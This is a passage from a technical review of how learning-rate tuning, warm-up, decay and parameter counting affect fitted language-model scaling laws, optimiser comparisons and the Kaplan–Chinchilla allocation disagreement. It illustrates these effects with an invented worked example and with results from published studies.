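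The same account could explain some of the spread in the exponents. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports an exponent of −0.32 for weights with fixed norms, so it describes an effective rate. For ordinary AdamW, this would correspond to an exponent of −0.64 at equilibrium and −0.32 well before it. The small model of Bjorck and colleagues was far past equilibrium and had an exponent of −0.67. Their 7-billion-parameter runs gave −0.30 and lasted only about 6,000 to 25,000 steps, around the time the norms would need to settle. The account cannot explain all of the spread, because their 350-million-parameter model was also well past equilibrium and its exponent was only about −0.4. But it does suggest that AdamW and the fixed-norm optimiser agree on −0.32 partly by coincidence.

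Yang and colleagues and Lingle found errors in opposite directions. The straight line was too low for the GPT-2-style models and the forecast was too high for the Qwen-like ones, so always adjusting the forecast upwards would not correct both. A short sweep of the full-size model is a better check. Yang and colleagues found that, for a given budget, extrapolating the effective rate from shorter runs of the full-size model was more accurate than extrapolating from smaller models.

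Filatov and colleagues offer another check, the norm of the output layer. With the best learning rate and batch size, this norm ended near 2⁷ for every training length from 2 to 137 billion tokens, and it changed little when they made the model up to 12 times wider or 32 times deeper. A developer could measure the norm in a well-tuned small run and look for the same value in the large one. A match does not show that the large run is well tuned, because poor combinations of learning rate and batch size can reach the same norm. The target also depends on the set-up, rising to about 2¹¹ for Adam with momentum.

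## What an untuned learning rate does to a scaling-law fit

Tuning the learning rate at every scale means a scaling-law study needs several times more compute, so researchers are tempted to use one rate throughout. The claim that this invalidates the law depends, among other things, on the resulting error being uneven across scales.

### The argument in four steps

The first premise is that a scaling law describes the tuned frontier, the lowest loss achievable at each scale by optimising the hyperparameters there. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) read L(N, D) this way in *Small-Scale Experiments*. So do developers, at least implicitly, when they use a law to choose the size of a model they intend to train as well as they can. But whether the premise holds depends on what the law is for. A law fitted to runs with one fixed recipe could still predict well how that recipe performs at a larger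 scale.

The second premise is that the best learning rate changes with scale. The sweeps described earlier strongly support this. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) also found that the best rate was 0.004 for their 12-million-parameter models and 0.001 for their billion-parameter models.

If the best learning rate falls steadily as models grow, a fixed rate is right at one size and increasingly wrong at sizes further away in either direction, so the excess loss it adds varies with scale. *Dobb* (2026) describes this excess with a parabola like the one Bjorck and colleagues fitted. For the Dobb optimiser, a rate off by a factor of √2 raises the final loss by about 0.002, and a rate off by a factor of two raises it by about 0.009.

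The fourth premise is that this excess loss changes the fitted exponents. It must change some of the fitted constants, but whether those include the exponents depends on how the excess varies with scale.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the reducible loss, meaning the part above E, is 1.0 at 10⁷ parameters and 0.5 at 10⁹ when a researcher tunes the learning rate at both sizes. A power law through these two points has the exponent

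ln(1.0/0.5) / ln(10⁹/10⁷) = 0.151

and predicts a reducible loss of 0.25 at 10¹¹ parameters. The table shows what happens if poor tuning raises one or both of the measured losses.

| Error | Loss at 10⁷ | Loss at 10⁹ | Fitted exponent | Prediction at 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.25 |
| Small model 0.1 too high | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.227 |
| Large model 0.1 too high | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.111 | 0.36 |
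| Both 10% too high | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.151 | 0.275 |
| Both 0.1 too high | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.327 |

A badly tuned learning rate makes scaling look better than it is if it raises the small model's loss, and worse if it raises the large model's. If it raises both losses by 10%, the exponent does not change. The predicted loss for the largest model is then 10% too high if that model is well tuned, but correct if it is tuned equally badly.

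The last row assumes that E is already known. In practice researchers estimate E from the fit, and with three or more sizes, adding 0.1 to the loss at every size would raise the fitted E by 0.1 and leave the exponent at 0.151. An error therefore leaves the exponents unchanged if it is the same percentage of the reducible loss at every scale, or if it is the same absolute amount at every scale and E is fitted.

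Lourie and colleagues derive the general rule for a straight-line fit to the logarithms of size and reducible loss. Let u_j be the logarithm of the j-th size, ū the average of these logarithms over K sizes, and u* the logarithm of the size to predict. An error of ε in the logarithm of the j-th loss shifts the predicted logarithm by ε times

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ_k (u_k − ū)²

In the example, h is −1 for the small model and 2 for the large one, so the same percentage error shifts the prediction twice as far when it occurs at the large end. With four sizes at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and a prediction at 268 million, the weights are about −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. An error at 8 million, near the middle of the range, therefore has little effect on the prediction. The weights always add up to 1, so an equal percentage error at every size changes the prediction by that same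 percentage and leaves the slope unchanged.

The rule also implies that uneven errors can cancel, since they bias the slope only if the percentage error tends to rise or fall with scale. Random tuning mistakes mostly add noise, whereas using one fixed learning rate at every scale is likely to produce such a trend.

Such a trend can also change the recommended model size. Suppose that β is also 0.151, so the true allocation exponent is 0.5, and that the tuning error affects only α. Tuning the small model badly then lowers the allocation exponent to 0.47, while tuning the large model badly raises it to 0.58. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the best model size grows 100-fold, but the two distorted laws give about 74-fold and 200-fold.

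### How large the bias could be

An excess of 0.1 may be too large for a realistic case. Whether it is depends on how far the best learning rate moves over the range of the fit, and the studies differ widely on this. *Dobb* gives a best rate proportional to N^−0.14, where the exponent combines the effects of larger models and longer training, so the best rate falls by a factor of only 1.9 over a hundredfold range of model sizes. In Li and colleagues' runs, it fell by a factor of four over a slightly narrower range. Bjorck and colleagues' law implies a factor of 12.6 over the hundredfold range if tokens grow in proportion to parameters.

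The table applies the curvature from *Dobb* to these three cases, using the same invented losses of 1.0 and 0.5. In each case the researcher tunes the rate at one size and reuses it at the other. The true exponent is 0.151.

| Change in the best rate | Excess loss | Exponent if the small model is mistuned | Exponent if the large model is mistuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.9 | 0.008 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
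| Factor of 4 | 0.037 | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Factor of 12.6 | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.104 |

In the first case, the biased law would be hard to tell from the correct one. In the last case, the bias is serious, especially when the researcher tunes a small model and uses its learning rate for larger ones, which takes less compute and is the more tempting approach. The larger figures are rough, because the parabola in *Dobb* fits well only within about a factor of two of the best learning rate.

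### How much tuning a small-scale law needs

Lourie and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of how tuning affects scaling-law fits. They suspected that many researchers had concluded scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters only because the small models were badly tuned. They fitted the usual loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions about the method, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test.

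At each model size, they randomly sampled seven hyperparameters: the peak learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warm-up length, AdamW's two averaging constants, and a constant in the position encoding. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smaller sizes and 64 at the largest. Each configuration trained at a constant learning rate after warm-up, for 32 tokens per parameter. They then branched off from eight points in each run and decayed the learning rate to almost zero, so each configuration gave losses with and without decay at eight training lengths.

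To see how much searching it takes to fit the law, they repeated the fit using only some of the configurations and tested each fit against the best losses from the entire search. The table gives their results, along with the chance that a random search of that size finds nothing within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. (Bits per character is the loss in base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of characters in the text.) These chances follow from the share of configurations that came that close, which was 7.9% for the 4-million-parameter model and 28.1% for the 134-million-parameter one.

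| Configurations per size | Fitted law | Chance of a miss, 4 million | Chance of a miss, 134 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | Visible, but extrapolates poorly | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 256 | Accurate | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With four configurations, most of the smallest models' losses would be far from the frontier, so it is not surprising that no law appeared. Even fits from 64 configurations extrapolated poorly, although by then a search was very unlikely to miss the threshold of 0.1 bits per character. That threshold is loose, because it is roughly 0.3 nats per token if a token averages a little over four characters, and a useful fit has to be much closer. With the full search and decayed learning rates, the typical error on the 268-million-parameter model was about 0.0045 bits per character.

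The share of good configurations grew with scale, and both larger models and longer training contributed. Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which a change of settings noticeably affects the loss. It fell towards one as the models grew. This matters because the expected gap between the best of M random runs and the true optimum shrinks as

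M^(−2/γ)

when random variation between runs is negligible. Running four times as many configurations halves the gap if γ is 4, cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2 and to a sixteenth if γ is 1.

A researcher who tries the same few configurations at each size will therefore usually end up further from the frontier with the small models, and the fitted law will tend to be too steep. So a researcher can follow the simple version of the rule, tuning at every scale, and still get a biased fit. The remedy is to try more configurations on the small models, which takes little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size, and one billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters or 1,024 runs at 34 million. The main runs for 256 configurations at each of the four small sizes would together use about a third of the compute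 of one billion-parameter run.

Large models still need a tuned learning rate, even though sensitivity fades with size. *Dobb* fits one curvature to all its model sizes, so a learning rate off by a given factor raises the loss by the same absolute amount in each. As the reducible loss shrinks, that increase becomes a larger share of it, and errors in the largest models also affect an extrapolation most. This is compatible with the fading sensitivity Lourie and colleagues found, because they counted acceptable settings over a very wide region, while *Dobb* describes rates close to the best one.

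Other improvements to the method made the fit more accurate, but the law was already visible without them. The simplest fit used the best single run at each size, without learning-rate decay. Choosing the best configuration for each combination of size and training length reduced the mean squared error on the test model by 50%, and decaying the learning rate reduced it by 98%. Since these errors are squared, the typical error fell by about 29% and 86%. How parameters were counted made little difference. Forcing α and β to be equal helped slightly on the test model but hurt on the validation models.

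Lourie and colleagues got the 98% figure by testing the decayed fit against decayed losses and the other fits against undecayed ones. It shows that the tuned frontier is much more regular when runs end with a decay, but it doesn't measure how badly an undecayed law would predict a decayed run.

The need for 256 configurations is also weak evidence about the learning rate alone, because the search covered seven hyperparameters. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. Only about 15% of random draws from that range fall within a factor of two of any given value, so four draws would all miss it about half the time. A researcher who varied only the learning rate could cover the whole range with 14 values evenly spaced on a log scale and always have one within a factor of √2 of the best. The experiment is strong evidence that bad settings can hide a scaling law, but it does not isolate the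 learning rate's effect.

Thorough tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable either. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs at every small size. The fitted laws gave similar predictions near the data but diverged farther from it. Their estimates of E varied widely, and E dominates the predicted loss at large scales.

### Evidence that the fit can survive poor tuning

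To test the role of the learning rate directly, Li and colleagues trained models with 12 million to a billion parameters at several rates, spaced at most a factor of two apart, and fitted the loss formula in five ways. One fit used the best rate for each combination of model size and training length. Three each used a single rate throughout, either 0.001, 0.002 or 0.004. The last pooled the runs at all rates.

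Using fixed learning rates changed the fitted law dramatically, as expected from the argument. But pooling the runs gave almost the same law as choosing the best rate each time, which Li and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The pooled data contain many badly tuned runs, so a rule requiring every point to be tuned would have excluded them.

The invented example suggests why pooling can work. If the sweep at each size covers a similar range on both sides of the best rate, the average excess loss is similar at every size, and E or the multiplying constants can absorb it. The fit also used a Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, so the worst runs would have counted for less. This explanation is plausible but untested, and a sweep whose range did not follow the best rate might distort the fit.

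In the simulation, the fit at a fixed learning rate of 0.001 matched its own data more closely than any other fit, and the fit at 0.004 came closest to the law of Hoffmann and colleagues. A small fitting error is therefore not good evidence that the learning rate was properly tuned, because mistuned runs can follow a smooth curve of their own. Agreement with a well-known law is not good evidence either.

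It is harder to say how much of the change came from the learning rate, because Li and colleagues also found that the law fitted to their runs could change substantially with the starting values for the fit, the method of minimising its error and the choice of checkpoints. This instability may explain some of the differences between the fixed-rate laws. Such results are often difficult to reproduce. Of the 51 scaling studies Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described the training set-up and only 17 released the measured scores or the checkpoints.

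In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) provide a test of what happens when the learning rate is off by the same factor at every model size. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters at constant learning rates adjusted for model size. They then retrained all 22 for 100 billion tokens at half those rates. For a third set, they took checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens of the original runs and trained each on 10% more tokens than it had already seen, decaying the learning rate to zero.

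The table gives the allocation exponent from two methods. The first takes the lowest loss at each compute budget from all the training curves, and the second fits the loss formula.

| Runs | Lowest loss at each budget | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates, first 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Half the original rates | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Original rates with a final decay | 0.597 | 0.699 |

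Halving every learning rate moved the exponent by only 0.014 with one method and 0.025 with the other, in opposite directions. Small shifts are expected when the rate is off by the same factor at every size. McLeish and colleagues report a larger effect of 0.055 for the first method, but they compare the halved-rate runs with the original runs at their full length of 350 billion tokens. Most of that difference comes from run length.

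Choices unrelated to the learning rate had larger effects. The two methods gave exponents that differed by 0.2 on the same original runs. Using only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens raised the first method's exponent from 0.458 to 0.799. A poor choice of checkpoints could still produce the wrong exponent even if every learning rate were perfectly tuned.

The final decay raised the exponent by almost 0.1 with the first method and left it unchanged with the second. The first method is probably less trustworthy here because it depends on a few points along the lower edge of the loss curves, and the decayed set has only ten checkpoints per model.

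### When leaving out decay changes nothing

The strongest evidence that the error can be harmless comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by starting from noise and correcting many tokens at once. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) wanted to tune both the batch size and the learning rate at each scale. To keep the compute manageable, they held the learning rate constant after warm-up, without decay, so each run gave usable losses at every training length.

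They checked this shortcut on models with 25 and 85 million parameters. Decaying the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a margin of 0.138 percentage points, and left the best learning rate and batch size almost unchanged. The same percentage held for their largest runs, with 3 billion and 10 billion parameters. They concluded that researchers can fit scaling laws without decay and lower the predicted loss by 2.45% afterwards.

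The algebra supports them if the percentage really is constant. Multiplying every loss by a constant c gives

cL = cE + cA/N^α + cB/D^β

Both exponents and the ratio A/B stay the same. The best model size for a given amount of compute depends only on these quantities, so it does not change. The fit keeps these values even though 2.45% of the total loss is a growing share of the reducible loss, because E shrinks by the same percentage. A researcher who kept E fixed at its old value would get a biased exponent.

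This result is about the decay, so it does not justify skipping the search for the best learning rate. Von Rütte and colleagues used a version of µP to transfer rates across model sizes, but still tried two or three rates at each batch size. At the largest scales, they estimated the loss without decay by extrapolating from the steps just before the decay began, which makes the comparison less direct than on small models.

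The constant factor probably does not hold for all language models. If decay had lowered every loss by 2.45% in the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, their mean squared error would have fallen by only about 5%, far less than 98%. In the experiments of Bergsma and colleagues, decay over the whole run also changed the best peak learning rate considerably. Von Rütte and colleagues used a short decay, which leaves most of the run unchanged, and this may be why their best rate did not change. Their models also differed from ordinary language models in training objective and optimiser, so researchers should repeat the check on ordinary models before relying on the constant factor.

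### Comparing optimisers against a tuned baseline

Researchers also use scaling laws to compare training methods, and poor tuning can decide the result. To compare two optimisers, they usually estimate how much more compute or text the older one needs to reach the same loss. Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in estimated compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the example of an exponent of 0.05, at which a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute.

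Several developers of new optimisers had claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) doubted the AdamW baselines behind these claims. Many of the earlier comparisons had used the AdamW settings from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Their tuned peak for a 130-million-parameter model was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

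They then compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For the smaller settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They found which hyperparameters needed new values at each scale and continued to tune those. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from formulas fitted to twelve smaller settings.

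No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based methods such as Muon and SOAP, but their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size and 160 tokens per parameter, AdamW had a slightly higher average benchmark score than Muon (67.15 compared with 66.98), though the difference is too small to mean much.

Small tuning errors could also change the ranking of the new methods. With a 520-million-parameter model, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value removed its advantage over Mars, an optimiser that reduces noise in the gradient. Using the same settings for every optimiser does not solve this, because their best values differ. Lion, for example, needed a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Rankings based on unfinished runs were also unreliable, since the loss curves of different optimisers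 can cross while the learning rate decays.

The shrinking advantage at larger sizes is more controversial. Qiu and colleagues argue that poor scaling of hyperparameters can cause it. They derived rules for adjusting each optimiser's learning rate to the model's width and depth, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (an older matrix-based method) stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without this scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared.

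As in the invented example, if a new optimiser is well tuned on small models and badly tuned on large ones, its fitted law is too flat and its advantage seems to fade. Wen and colleagues fitted laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Such an error could produce this kind of forecast. They did adjust the settings for scale, so the runs of Qiu and colleagues, which used unscaled settings, do not directly refute the prediction. Wen and colleagues also checked their predicted settings for AdamW with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters and came within 0.003 of the best loss. A similar check for Muon would be more informative about the fading advantage.

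Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, also found a lasting advantage for their optimiser, ADANA. It averages gradients over increasingly long periods as training continues. They fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each optimiser, using the five best peak learning rates at each model size. AdamW needed up to 40% more compute than ADANA to reach the same loss, and the gap grew with scale up to 2.6 billion parameters. Optimisers that performed about equally well at small scale differed more as the models grew, so a comparison at one size would have missed this change.

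Fitting a rule for each optimiser makes the comparison fairer, but the two largest models still used extrapolated learning rates. Ferbach and colleagues also used small batches of 65,536 tokens and did not tune every competitor equally. They set AdEMAMix's hyperparameters to imitate ADANA's schedules instead of searching for the best values. The result against AdamW is therefore more convincing than the one against AdEMAMix.

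Even careful tuning may not settle which of two methods is better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise the input to each layer (pre-norm) with ones that normalise after adding the layer's output (post-norm). They tried over 500 post-norm configurations at each of two small sizes, four times as many as for pre-norm, because post-norm was much harder to tune. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they trained. When they extrapolated with a separate E for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm, but with a shared E, pre-norm stayed ahead.

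## The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement as a test

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a much lower allocation exponent than Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020, and they attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Other researchers have since repeated the 2020 experiment and corrected it one step at a time. Their results show how much of the error came from the schedule, how much from poor tuning, and how much from causes unrelated to the learning rate.

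### Two recommendations for one budget

With ten times more compute, the law of Kaplan and colleagues recommends a model about 5.4 times larger trained on 1.9 times more text. The exponent of about 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found recommends multiplying both by about 3.2. Over a large range of compute, this becomes an enormous difference. The 2020 fit was

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ · (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

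At 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, the Kaplan scaling law gives a model with roughly 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about that much compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 already includes a correction for batch size, without which it was 0.88. Nearly all their runs used batches of about 0.5 million tokens, which is too many for a small model early in training. They estimated a critical batch size, above which larger batches mostly waste text. By their formula, it is about 40,000 tokens at a loss of 6 and about a million at a loss of 3. To correct the exponent, they calculated how much compute each run would have needed with a much smaller batch.

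Developers roughly followed the 2020 law when they built several large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 1.1 tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had 0.5. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but it tests the recommended size at only one compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues had no other pair of comparable runs at that scale.

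### The schedule explanation

Kaplan and colleagues normally used the same 131-billion-token schedule for every model, with 3,000 warm-up steps followed by cosine decay to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that losses measured partway through such a schedule make shorter training look worse than it is. They wrote that this "eventually contributes to the conclusion" that model size should grow faster than data. They also noted that most of their own models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

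The schedule argument is incomplete because Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched cosine schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. The exponent would change only if the missing decay shifted the best model size by a different factor at small budgets than at large ones. If it shifted the best size by 20% at every budget, the exponent would stay the same.

Kaplan and colleagues listed a different learning-rate problem among their caveats. They had tuned the learning rate, but they noted that the best value depends on how close a run gets to convergence, and that a higher one might work for a short run. They did not try higher rates for runs that stopped short of convergence. By their own analysis, compute-efficient training always stops short of convergence, so they had not checked the learning rate for the runs that determined the allocation exponent.

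### Correcting the experiment step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested these explanations with over 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and compute budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Using two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, they started with the 2020 study's batch size, schedule and method of counting parameters, then made corrections one after another.

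| Experiment | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and β₂, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

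The reproduction gave an exponent close to the unadjusted 0.88. The final experiment gave one almost exactly equal to the 0.5 of Hoffmann and colleagues, and its predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both model size and compute, perhaps because it shared its weights with the input embedding, which needs almost no compute. By Porian and colleagues' count, the layer holds 94% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 8% in their largest.

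Leaving it out makes model size seem to grow faster than it does. Suppose the best model really grows 100-fold when compute grows 10,000-fold, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the omission makes the model seem to grow 1,000-fold, then compute, which is calculated from model size, seems to grow 100,000-fold. The exponent is then 3/5, or 0.6.

**Warm-up.** The 3,000 warm-up steps took 1.57 billion tokens. At the smallest compute budget, the tuned law recommends a run of about 180 million tokens, which would have ended with the learning rate at 11% of its peak. Small models therefore did better when they trained for much longer than the tuned law recommends, because this let them finish the warm-up. Beyond that point, the best number of tokens rose slowly with compute, so it seemed that most of the extra compute should go to larger models.

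Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters. When they tested other warm-up lengths on a 108-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion tokens, warm-ups of one to four tokens per parameter gave losses between 3.528 and 3.536. A warm-up of 16 tokens per parameter, which took up most of the run, gave a loss of 3.586.

**Decay.** At these budgets, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. A cosine planned for 131 billion tokens has barely moved by then:

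½ · (1 + cos(π · 10/131)) = 0.986

The learning rate was still within 1.5% of its peak, so the 2020 schedule was effectively constant for all the best runs. Porian and colleagues instead gave each run its own cosine schedule, which decayed to 1% of the peak by the end of the run. This lowered the exponent by only 0.03. One plausible reason is that the best runs had all lacked decay to a similar extent, so adding it had a similar effect at both ends of the range.

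With batches of 0.5 million tokens, the best runs at the smallest budgets last only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues therefore searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, checked the trend at 220 million, and extrapolated it to the other models. The smallest model used batches of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013, and the largest used 1.3 million tokens and 0.0024. In the earlier experiments, every model had used the same batch size and a learning rate of 0.003.

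They also had to tune β₂. With the usual value of 0.95, AdamW averages squared gradients over roughly the last 20 steps. Small batches give noisier gradients, so the average needs to cover more steps. A β₂ of 0.99 worked better for the smaller models. When the search used only 0.95, the best batch size stopped shrinking for the smallest models and the trend was less clear.

### How much each correction explains

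The results contradict the usual reading of the schedule explanation. If two laws agree at the largest budget in these experiments, an exponent difference of 0.03 makes their recommended model sizes differ by a factor of only about 1.4 at Chinchilla's budget, which is 23,000 times larger. The full gap between exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 makes them differ by a factor of about 30.

However, warm-up is also part of the learning-rate schedule, and correcting it lowered the exponent by 0.10. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that the original explanation could cover both warm-up and decay. They take it to mean decay because the supporting experiment varied only the decay and later papers read it that way. The schedule did distort the 2020 exponent, but mainly through warm-up.

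Decay also lowered the best loss at each budget, and the improvement grew with compute. By contrast, shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones. The exponent depends on the model size at which each IsoFLOP curve reaches its minimum, and decay can lower the whole curve without changing that size much. A researcher can therefore get the allocation right with a constant learning rate and still overestimate the loss of a model trained with decay.

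The table understates the effect of tuning. The final experiment had no decay, so it should be compared with the third row, where the learning rate was also nearly constant. By that comparison, tuning lowered the exponent by 0.105 on RefinedWeb, about as much as shortening the warm-up did. The table also doesn't show how decay would affect a tuned experiment.

One further experiment suggests that the order of the corrections had little effect on how much tuning mattered. Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and the incomplete compute count, and got an exponent of 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118 if it comes first and by 0.105 if it comes after those two corrections. The 0.717 is also close to the adjusted 0.73 from 2020, which makes sense because that adjustment was meant to correct for the batch size.

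The learning rate's separate effect is much harder to determine, because Porian and colleagues changed it together with the batch size and β₂, and they single out the batch size as the main concern. Their starting point also differed slightly from the 2020 setup. Kaplan and colleagues used a rule that lowered the learning rate for larger models, while the first four experiments in the table used 0.003 for all models. The tuned rates are roughly six to nine times higher than that rule gives. This fits the caveat about short runs, although differences in architecture and batch size could explain much of the gap.

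Poor tuning raises the allocation exponent here, although it lowered the exponent in the last section's invented example. In that example, the small models were badly tuned, and the error affected only the model-size term. Here, an oversized batch hurt short runs most because they had the fewest steps. This makes the benefit of more text look larger at small budgets and smaller at large ones, which raises β and therefore the allocation exponent.

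Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. This could favour models trained at that ratio and so bias the final result towards it. They estimated what would happen if every model had ideal settings for every training length, and the exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from the 2020 value. This suggests that the tuning did not produce the result, but the estimate relies on losses from partway through the tuning runs and covers only the smaller budgets.

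### An exponent of 0.5 without much tuning

Hoffmann and colleagues, who established the exponent of 0.5, did not tune the learning rate at every scale. They say they chose hyperparameters other than model size and training length from existing work and "experimental heuristics". Their peak learning rates, at most 0.0002, were less than a tenth of the tuned rate that Porian and colleagues used for their 901-million-parameter model. The architectures differ, so this does not prove that the rates were too low by that much, but they were probably not the best.

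This counts against the claim that a scaling law is valid only if the learning rate was tuned at every scale. The likely explanation is model size. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, poor settings hurt small models most and affected a 901-million-parameter model only slightly. Halving that model's learning rate raised the loss from 2.943 to 2.947, and doubling it raised the loss to 2.964. Porian and colleagues also note that the other two problems fade with scale, because the last layer becomes a small part of the model and any fixed warm-up eventually becomes a small part of the run. A study that uses mostly large models therefore needs less tuning.

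Careful tuning did make the loss itself more predictable. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a constant term to the best loss at each budget, and it extrapolated well only in the tuned experiment. To test the fit, they trained the 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about three times their largest budget, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning, but it is not a reliable one, since the fixed-rate runs described in the last section followed a smooth law of their own.

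### What the tuning cost

A scaling experiment took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOPs with a constant learning rate and 2.99 × 10²⁰ with matched cosine schedules. Each budget was twice the one before it, so the smaller budgets together required about as much compute as the largest. Reusing the constant-rate runs for several budgets therefore saved about half the compute.

The search for good settings took another 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Porian and colleagues used its results for both text collections, so the search and the two tuned experiments took 5.12 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total. Two untuned experiments with cosine decay took more, 5.98 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. In hindsight, they could have found similar settings with models of at most 57 million parameters, using only 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For estimating only the allocation exponent, tuning was a better use of compute than matching the decay.

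### An independent explanation

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. If a model's width and depth grow in proportion, the parameters in its layers grow as the cube of the width, while those in its embeddings grow only in proportion to the width. The total is therefore

N_total = N + ω · N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings and ω is about 47,500 for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. Embeddings make up half the total when N is about 10 million.

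Pearce and Song put this into the 2022 loss formula and simulated training for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, the range of the 2020 study. They then fitted the best model size while ignoring the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The fitted exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, even though the formula's true exponent was close to 0.5. In this calculation the relationship is not really a power law, because the local exponent is about 0.76 for extremely small models and about 0.51 for very large ones.

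This seems to leave nothing for warm-up to explain, but Porian and colleagues found that warm-up mattered almost as much as the parameter count. The difference may come from the range of model sizes. The simulation includes models with under a thousand non-embedding parameters, where the omission is far more serious than in any model Porian and colleagues trained. The simulated runs also have no warm-up, so they could not have revealed its effect.

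Pearce and Song also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. This is the only test in either study that varied the learning rate alone.

| Learning rate | Exponent, counting all parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best of four values for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best value, one cosine run per model | 0.46 |
| Best value, six cosine runs of different lengths per model | 0.49 |

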